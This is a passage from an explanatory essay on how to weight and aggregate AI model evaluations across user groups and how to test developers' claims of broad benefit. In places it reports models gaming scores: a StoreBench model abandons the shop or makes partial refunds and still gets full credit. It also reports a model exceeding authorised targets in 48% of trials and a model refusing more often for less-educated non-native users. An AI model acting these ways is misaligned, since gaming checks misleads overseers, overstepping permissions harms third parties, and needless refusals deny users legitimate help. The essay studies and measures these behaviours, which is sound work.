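| Random weights | Draw many sets of weights and count the winners | Z wins 38%, X 32% and Y 30% |
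| Leaving one test out | Remove each test in turn and rescale the other weights | X wins without the students' test; otherwise Y wins |
| Results by group | Publish each group's scores beside the average | Y is the worst model for group C |

Looking for secure leads first saves effort because no positive weights can reverse them. To check whether tests are redundant, the evaluator should use the models buyers are choosing between, since weaker models can make the tests look more similar than they are. Three models are too few to estimate correlations reliably, but the negative correlations here correctly suggest that the groups want different things.

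The random weights don't show that Z has a 38% chance of being the best model, because this method treats every set of weights as equally plausible. Each group therefore gets a third on average, which favours Z. It is more useful to vary the weights only within a defensible range. For example, if a survey's estimates of the groups' sizes could be off by two percentage points, the evaluator can draw weights from that range. X and Y would then each win some of the time, and Z never would.

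Sha and Zhao tried every set of four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The best set kept about 97% of model pairs in their original order, and the worst kept 88%. They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the weights do, but leaving out a test is the same as setting its weight to zero. The makers of an index should therefore explain why they left out a language or profession, as well as why coding gets 25% of the weight.

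If different defensible weights put different systems first, the evaluator can report a tie or name the leader for each kind of user. A small lead may also be due to chance, so the evaluator should repeat the tests or resample the questions before arguing over small differences in weights.

### Two populations that votes cannot tell apart

These checks are much harder on a leaderboard built from votes, because its table usually has no rows for user groups. Arena chooses which pairs of models to compare to make its scores more precise, without considering who is voting. Haghtalab and colleagues show what this can miss by comparing their population, split 60% to 40% between opposite rankings, with a second imaginary one.

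They call the six models a to f, in the majority's order. The second population has ten equally large groups, all of which rank f fourth:

| Favourite | Rankings, each held by 10% of users |
|---|---|
| a | abcfde, aebfdc, adefcb, adefbc, acdfeb |
| b | bedfac, bcefad, bcefda |
| c | cbdfea, cdafbe |

In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. For example, a beats f in the table because six of the ten groups put a in their top three. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the models from a to f in both populations. Any other rule that uses only the vote totals for each pair, such as the Borda count or a maximal lottery, must also give both populations the same result.

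But the result serves the two populations differently. In the population with ten groups, each person's favourite is among the top three models, while 40% of the other population likes those three least. The operator would have to know which votes came from the same person to discover this difference.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want to ensure that a leaderboard's top places include something for every large group. They use a condition called local stability. A set $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

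$$P(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top one, top two, top three and so on. In the population with opposite orders, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. The limit for a top three is 33%, so the alphabetical ranking fails. It also fails for the top four and top five, where the limits are 25% and 20%. Moving f to second place fixes the problem, because everyone then has their favourite in the top two.

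Local stability protects only groups that are large enough. Group C in the running example has 10% of the users, so a top ten could leave out its favourite and still be locally stable. Frequent voters also get more protection if they appear more often in the operator's sample.

Their algorithm chooses $k$ models in rounds, with about half of them chosen in the first round, about a quarter in the second, and so on. Each round considers only the users whom earlier rounds have not satisfied. The algorithm first constructs a lottery over possible sets of models that is approximately fair to these users. A user is satisfied with a set if its best model is at least as good for them as the best model in about a quarter of the sets drawn from the lottery. The algorithm then chooses the set that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied.

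The share of unsatisfied users falls to a quarter or less in each round, while the number of new models only halves. Ignoring small sampling errors, the share of users who prefer one particular outside model to the whole set is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{t-1} \frac{4}{k/2^t} = \frac{16}{k}.$$

This guarantee is weak. The bound for a top ten is 160% of users, and it rules nothing out for lists of 16 models or fewer. Haghtalab and colleagues build a full ranking by choosing sets of one, two, four, eight and more models and listing them in that order, which makes the bound up to four times as large.

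The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of request from a public set of LMArena votes, then simulated users whose preferences clustered around each category's ranking. When users in a category mostly agreed, the top four and top five models in the standard Bradley–Terry ranking failed local stability. For the top five, this means more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred one outside model to all five. With moderate disagreement only the top five failed, and with strong disagreement nothing failed, because no large group shared a favourite. The new algorithm passed every time, as did a simpler one that adds one model at a time but has no comparable guarantee.

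The simulation used real votes but made-up users, so it doesn't show how many actual visitors the ranking fails. To use the new method, Arena would also have to ask each visitor for several comparisons and choose them based partly on that visitor's earlier answers. A single vote from a visitor provides too little information.

### Letting users set the weights

A leaderboard could instead let users choose the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena, collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the requests were about programming or AI. The ranking for home maintenance was almost the same as the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data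 processing.

They then built a website where people can select categories of request, give some of them double weight and read examples. The ranking changes immediately. In 45-minute interviews, ten people with experience of AI models each used it to choose among ten models for a particular purpose. One participant had expected Claude Opus to be best, but found Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered for the job. Another, choosing a model for mathematics teaching, kept the school and early university topics and removed the advanced ones. A third ignored a model's 100% win rate in one category because it was based on very few votes.

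Participants said the tool helped them justify their choices, but the study didn't test whether they chose better models. Jung and colleagues warn that people may set weights with narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of the task. Someone could also keep changing the weights until a favourite model wins.

New weights also can't correct misleading votes. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct, voters chose it only 74% of the time. Voters also picked a winner in 79% of the more than 1,000 requests that were just greetings, such as "hi there", although the answers often barely differed.

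Weights also cannot add requests that nobody made. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users, 86% of whom had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. They then rewrote standard programming problems as different kinds of user might ask them. For an imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on 9% of the original problems but on 94% of the rewritten ones. With neutral rewording, the figure was 8%. These numbers are uncertain because language models judged the answers, and a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the personalised versions. But the results suggest that "programming" may be too broad a category for one weight, since a beginner and an expert can want different answers to the same problem.

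### When weights become training targets

Publishing the weights lets users criticise them, but it also tells developers which improvements will raise a model's rank. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the three groups in the running example, and spending $e_g$ on group $g$ raises its score in proportion to $\sqrt{e_g}$. Each extra hour on a group then helps less than the previous one. The developer gains most on the index by maximising

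$$\sum_g w_g \sqrt{e_g},$$

which means spending effort in proportion to $w_g^2$. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, programmers get 60% of the effort, students 38% and group C 2.4%. With weights by request, group C gets 0.4%. The exact shares depend on how quickly returns diminish. If scores rose with the logarithm of effort, for example, effort would match the weights. In both versions, a group with no weight gets nothing.

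There is some evidence that developers respond to rankings. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on LMArena before it released Llama 4, and that some companies could choose which scores to publish. Publishing only the highest score can raise a company's rating even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average.

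The makers of indexes also expect developers to target them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index, which added private tests and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions "to prevent gaming". In version 4.3, the weight of tests with private tasks or answers rose from 40% to 45%, according to an announcement reposted by The Code. The company had already replaced three older tests in January, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, as VentureBeat noted. These changes show that the company takes the problem seriously, but not how much developers had tuned their models to the tests.

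Private questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still put more effort into coding because coding has 25% of the weight. That effort can be useful if the tests are good. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five shop scenarios, using nearly the same scoring formula as the benchmark. Its average score on eleven other scenarios rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. About two thirds of the improvement in the score came from the business component, which has 70% of the weight.

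Training on a score is more harmful if a system can raise the score without doing the work. In an early version of StoreBench, a model that abandoned the shop after 5 of 60 periods got full marks for continuity, and one that refunded 80 cents on the dollar got full credit for refunds. The researchers closed these loopholes and wrote a program that tries all the known tricks, which now scores 0.04 on average. A developer could still raise a model's score by training it to run the shop better, but would focus mainly on profit, because reliable shipping and refunds have less than a third of profit's weight in the score.

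## Checking a claim that a model is broadly beneficial

Indexes and leaderboards compare models on tests, but developers often also tell the public that their systems benefit people in general, and sometimes that they benefit everyone. Such a claim combines many people's results into one verdict, so it depends on the same choices of people, scale, rule and weights. An evaluator has to work out what the claim means before checking it.

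### What developers promise

OpenAI's mission, as stated in its *Charter*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) traces the word "all" to a 2024 revision of the statement, which previously mentioned only "humanity".

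In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive makes several different claims about who will benefit (Altman, 2026). He wants a future where "everyone can have an excellent life", expects that "most people could live more meaningful lives", and believes that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole". The last claim could be true even if a minority lost badly, as long as others gained more. Altman seems to allow for this, because he also promises to minimise "local harms".

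Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* recorded this commitment as still in force in September 2026. Google also writes of products "benefiting people everywhere", which is a stronger claim than one about overall benefits.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) describes each Claude model as Anthropic's best attempt at a model that is "safe and beneficial for the world". It also says people should leave conversations with Claude "feeling better off". The document distinguishes the people Claude works for from third parties whose interests Claude should consider. A survey of users would leave out those third parties, so it could test whether users feel better off but not whether the model is safe and beneficial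 for the world.

Launch posts are usually more specific. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls its model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and supports this with task scores, such as 72.6% on a simulation of computer work, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The page title of Google's launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* by Kavukcuoglu (2026), describes the model as "now available for everyone". That is a claim about access, and people can have access to a system that does little for them.

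No test of a current model can refute a mission about future AGI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also distinguishes its own goal of benefiting humanity from what its models should do, which is follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users within set limits. OpenAI argues that letting a model decide which instructions are good for society would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone. OpenAI tests whether its models behave as intended, but a model could pass every such test and still do little for the people in group C.

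### Five meanings and three baselines

The phrases quoted above suggest at least four different meanings, and the ethics of distribution adds a fifth.

| Meaning | Phrase that suggests it | What an evaluator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | "benefits all of humanity" | Nobody does worse than under the baseline |
| Most people gain | "most people could live more meaningful lives" | More than half of a representative sample do better |
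| The average rises | "hugely beneficial on the whole" | Gains exceed losses on a scale that makes them comparable |
| The worst-off gain | None of those quoted | People with the worst results under the baseline do better |
| Nobody falls below a floor | "everyone can have an excellent life" | Every group reaches a threshold fixed in advance |

All of these except the floor also need a baseline, which could be no AI, the developer's previous model or a rival's model. Suppose a company offers model Y from the running example, its previous model was Z, and its rival offers X. Without AI, programmers would score 60 on their tasks, students 45 and group C 30.

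| Claim about Y | Compared with no AI | Compared with Z | Compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | True | False: group C loses 22 | False: programmers lose 20 and group C loses 5 |
| Most people gain | True: 100% | True: 90% | False: 40% |
| The average rises, by person | True: by 19.2 | True: by 5.6 | True: by 0.7 |
| The worst-off group gains | True: from 30 to 40 | False: from 62 to 40 | False: from 45 to 40 |
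| No group scores below 50 | False | False | False |

The company could truthfully advertise that Y benefits everyone, because every group does better with Y than without AI. But if the company withdraws Z on the same day, people with health questions lose 22 points.

A system can be beneficial on average even if most of its users lose. In the bridge example by Gans, doubling the number of supports shortens the spans from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4, but 80% of tasks still fall on the long spans. The squared error $\sigma^2$ averages one sixth of a span's length, but it is highest in the middle of the span and falls to zero at the supports. If we set the stakes parameter $q$ to 0.6, his formula $1-\sigma^2/q$ gives an average benefit of 0.06. But the benefit is negative for tasks in the middle 63% of each long span. These make up about 51% of all tasks, so most users lose if each has one task.

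Claims about how many people gain are harder to test than claims about averages. Suppose a trial randomly gives half the participants an assistant, and 60% of them solve a problem, compared with 50% of the others, an average gain of 10 percentage points. The assistant may have helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because each person works either with the assistant or without it. Evaluators can learn more by having each person do several similar tasks, some with help and some without.

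### Using a system, preferring it and being better off

Usage is the easiest evidence to collect, but people may use a system because their employer requires it or nothing better is available. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for user benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which implies that time spent can't be the measure of benefit. Askell and colleagues warn that technology can serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones.

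Asking users whether a system helped them is better, but they can be wrong. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is no guide to current systems. But the programmers' mistake is still a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone.

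A model can also score well on a test without helping the people who use it. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Some participants consulted a language model and the others used any source they liked. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in at most 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant information from users. The running example still has the same weakness, because Z's 62 points for health questions measure the model's answers and not what patients do with them.

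### Comparisons that hold under every admissible set of weights

Even with good measures of benefit, evaluators may disagree about weights. Amartya Sen's method for uncertain scales, known as intersection, works for weights too. An evaluator first specifies a set $\mathcal{W}$ of admissible weights, meaning those that someone could reasonably defend. Model $m$ then ranks above model $m'$ only if

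$$\sum_g w_g\,\bigl[s_g(m)-s_g(m')\bigr] > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

The result is a partial ordering, because pairs on which the admissible weights disagree stay unranked.

Suppose the admissible weightings are counting requests, counting persons and every mixture of the two. The evaluator only needs to check the first two, because a model that scores higher than another under both also scores higher under every mixture. X and Y both beat Z under these two weightings, so the evaluator can rank them above Z. X beats Y when requests are counted, but Y beats X when persons are counted, so the evaluator can't rank X against Y. If weighting groups equally is also admissible, the evaluator can't rank any pair, because Z beats both X and Y under that weighting.

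The evaluator can also ask which weights would give Z the highest average. Z has a higher average than Y if $22w_C > 6w_A + 12w_B$, and a higher average than X if $16w_B + 17w_C > 26w_A$. Z can meet both conditions only if group C has more than about 28% of the weight. All three models tie when group C has about 28%, programmers about 39% and students about 33%.

| Group C's weight | What holds however the others divide the rest |
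|---|---|
| Below about 21% | Y beats Z |
| About 21% to 28% | Z is never first, but whether X or Y beats it depends on the division |
| About 28% to 60% | Z is first for some divisions |
| Above about 60% | Z is first |

Group C makes up 10% of people and 5% of requests, so anyone who calls Z the best model by average score has to explain why this group should count for far more than its share. The stakes of health questions might justify it. The narrower claim that Y beats Z on average holds however programmers and students are weighted, as long as group C's weight stays below 21%.

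If every set of weights is allowed, including sets that put all the weight on one group, one model ranks above another only when every group does better with it. Checking a claim that everyone gains therefore requires no agreement on weights and no comparison between people's gains, but few models will meet that standard.

With this method, a developer can make a favourable comparison look robust by calling only convenient weights admissible. Publishing the set of admissible weights before testing helps, and so does letting the affected groups propose weights. Critics may also find a partial ordering unhelpful when a school has to buy a system. Sen accepted that rankings can be incomplete, and the school can at least see from the ordering that choosing between X and Y requires a judgment about whom to favour.

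### Benchmarks with many winners

Publishing results for a whole family of weights makes later scores less reliable, because developers often adjust a model after seeing its score and then test it again on the same questions. Some changes raise the score only by luck with those questions, and a developer who keeps every apparent improvement keeps these too. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that limits this problem by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

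Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how many test questions a benchmark needs, in the worst case, to stay accurate after $k$ submissions when users can ask for the best score under any weights. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions grows in proportion to $\log k$. If the number of criteria also grows with $\log k$, the number of questions grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

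The difference arises because more models can be "best". In one of the paper's examples, three models arrive in turn and are scored on two criteria. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The second beats the first under equal weights, and the third beats both if only the second criterion counts. Each arrival therefore changes the best score under some weights, and developers learn something about the hidden questions. The same would happen with X, Y and Z, since each wins under some weights.

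Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that chose at random between two existing models for each question. They used the leaderboard's feedback to combine these systems by majority vote, so that the final system exploited luck on the test. A false winner is a system that beats the original models on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking.

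| What the leaderboard reveals | False winners, average of four benchmarks | False winners on HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| New records for the average score | 48.5% of trials | 0.8% |
| Task scores of every system that no earlier one dominates | 95.2% of trials | 99.2% |

These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, readers checking a claim of broad benefit need separate results for each group so they can apply their own weights, and publishing those results makes a benchmark easier to overfit. A developer can reduce this conflict by publishing detailed results and then testing the final claim once, on fresh questions not used in development.

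### Who still gets worse results

Differences between languages are the best measured. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark by Weihao Xuan and colleagues, tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions translated into 29 languages. Accuracy differed by up to 24.3% between languages with many resources and those with few. Identical questions make the comparison fair in one respect, but translated exam questions may not be what speakers of those languages would ask.

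Some gaps between languages have narrowed considerably. OpenAI reports its models' accuracy on professionally translated exam questions. GPT-4o, from 2024, got about 84% right in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got about 91% and 81%, which cut the gap from 22 points to 10. On this test, at least, OpenAI could have claimed that GPT-5 served speakers of both languages better and that Yoruba speakers, the worse-served group, gained more.

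Most languages have no comparable figures. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Of these, 73.6% scored below 10 and only 2.4% above 50. Apertus, one of the models in the index, lists 1,849 languages, but the broadest of the nine benchmarks covers 204 and tests only translation. Massoud and Ahmadi regard claims about a model's performance in a language as unverifiable if no benchmark covers that language.

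The index measures resources, not model performance. It also counts languages equally, so 73.6% of languages account for a far smaller share of people. Still, it gives reason to distrust an average for "low-resource languages". Researchers have applied that label to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and others with over a billion.

Performance can also vary between people who write in the same language. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested models from 2024 by adding short descriptions of the user to identical questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no description. Those models are obsolete, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the test is easy to repeat. An evaluator could vary a user's education, country or disability in the same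 way, although invented descriptions can't replace testing with real users. Someone who relies on a screen reader, for example, may struggle with the layout of an answer that scores well for accuracy.

AI can also reduce differences between users. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond covered 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer had introduced an AI assistant in stages several years earlier. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved most, in both speed and quality. The most skilled gained a little speed but lost a little quality, so it would have been wrong to claim that the assistant improved everyone's work.

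### Effects on people who don't use the system

All these results measure effects on users and leave out everyone else. Suppose a recruitment assistant makes 10 recruiters better off by 20 points each and 1,000 applicants worse off by 1 point each. The average user gains 20 points, but the total effect is 200 − 1,000 = −800. A user-weighted score can also be too low. If researchers use a model to develop a vaccine, most of the people the vaccine protects may never have used a chatbot.

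Comparing users with non-users can overstate an AI system's total benefit. If applicants with an AI assistant get jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants without one, users may gain 5 points and non-users lose 5. The comparison then shows a benefit of 10 points, although the total gain is zero.

Economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested whether a job-placement programme in France hurt job seekers who didn't receive its help. They randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers who received help in 235 areas, from none to all, and compared people without help across areas. They found that participants gained partly by displacing other job seekers. An AI developer could work with employers or local authorities to introduce an assistant in the same way and survey people who don't use it. This design would suit local effects such as competition for jobs, but not a false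 rumour that spreads across the whole country.

Developers can test for some harms to others before release. OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement. The risk would not show up in user ratings, since a user may be happy with a task that a model completed by breaking into someone else's system. But even zero failures in, say, 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

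### A claim that someone could check

A developer can fairly reply that nobody can measure everyone's welfare. There are too many people, many effects take years to appear, and the company can't observe most of those who never use its products. Demanding complete proof would also be unfair, because nobody asks for it from makers of cars or search engines. The developer doesn't need such proof to make a narrower claim, however. For example:

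> Our new model answers at least 85% of questions about common medicines correctly in each of twelve named languages. Its accuracy in each language is at most two percentage points below that of the model it replaces.

This claim specifies a task, a list of groups, a floor and a baseline, and another organisation could repeat the test. Suppose the developer uses 2,000 fresh questions per language and both models are about 90% accurate. The margin of error is about 1.3 points for each model and, if their errors are independent, about 1.9 points for the difference between them. If the new model scored one point lower in some language, the developer could not rule out a drop of more than two points and would have to test more questions or drop the claim.

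The example leaves out speakers of other languages, and it doesn't show that patients make better decisions. The developer could test whether they do by randomly assigning patients to the model or to their usual sources, as Bean and colleagues did, and publish the result as a separate claim. Someone other than the developer should help choose the twelve languages, since the developer could pick only languages its model handles well.

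A company that publishes results for each language reveals its weakest one, which puts it at a disadvantage against a competitor that only promises to benefit everyone. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by asking all developers for the same figures. A hospital, for instance, could ask for each model's accuracy in every language its patients speak.
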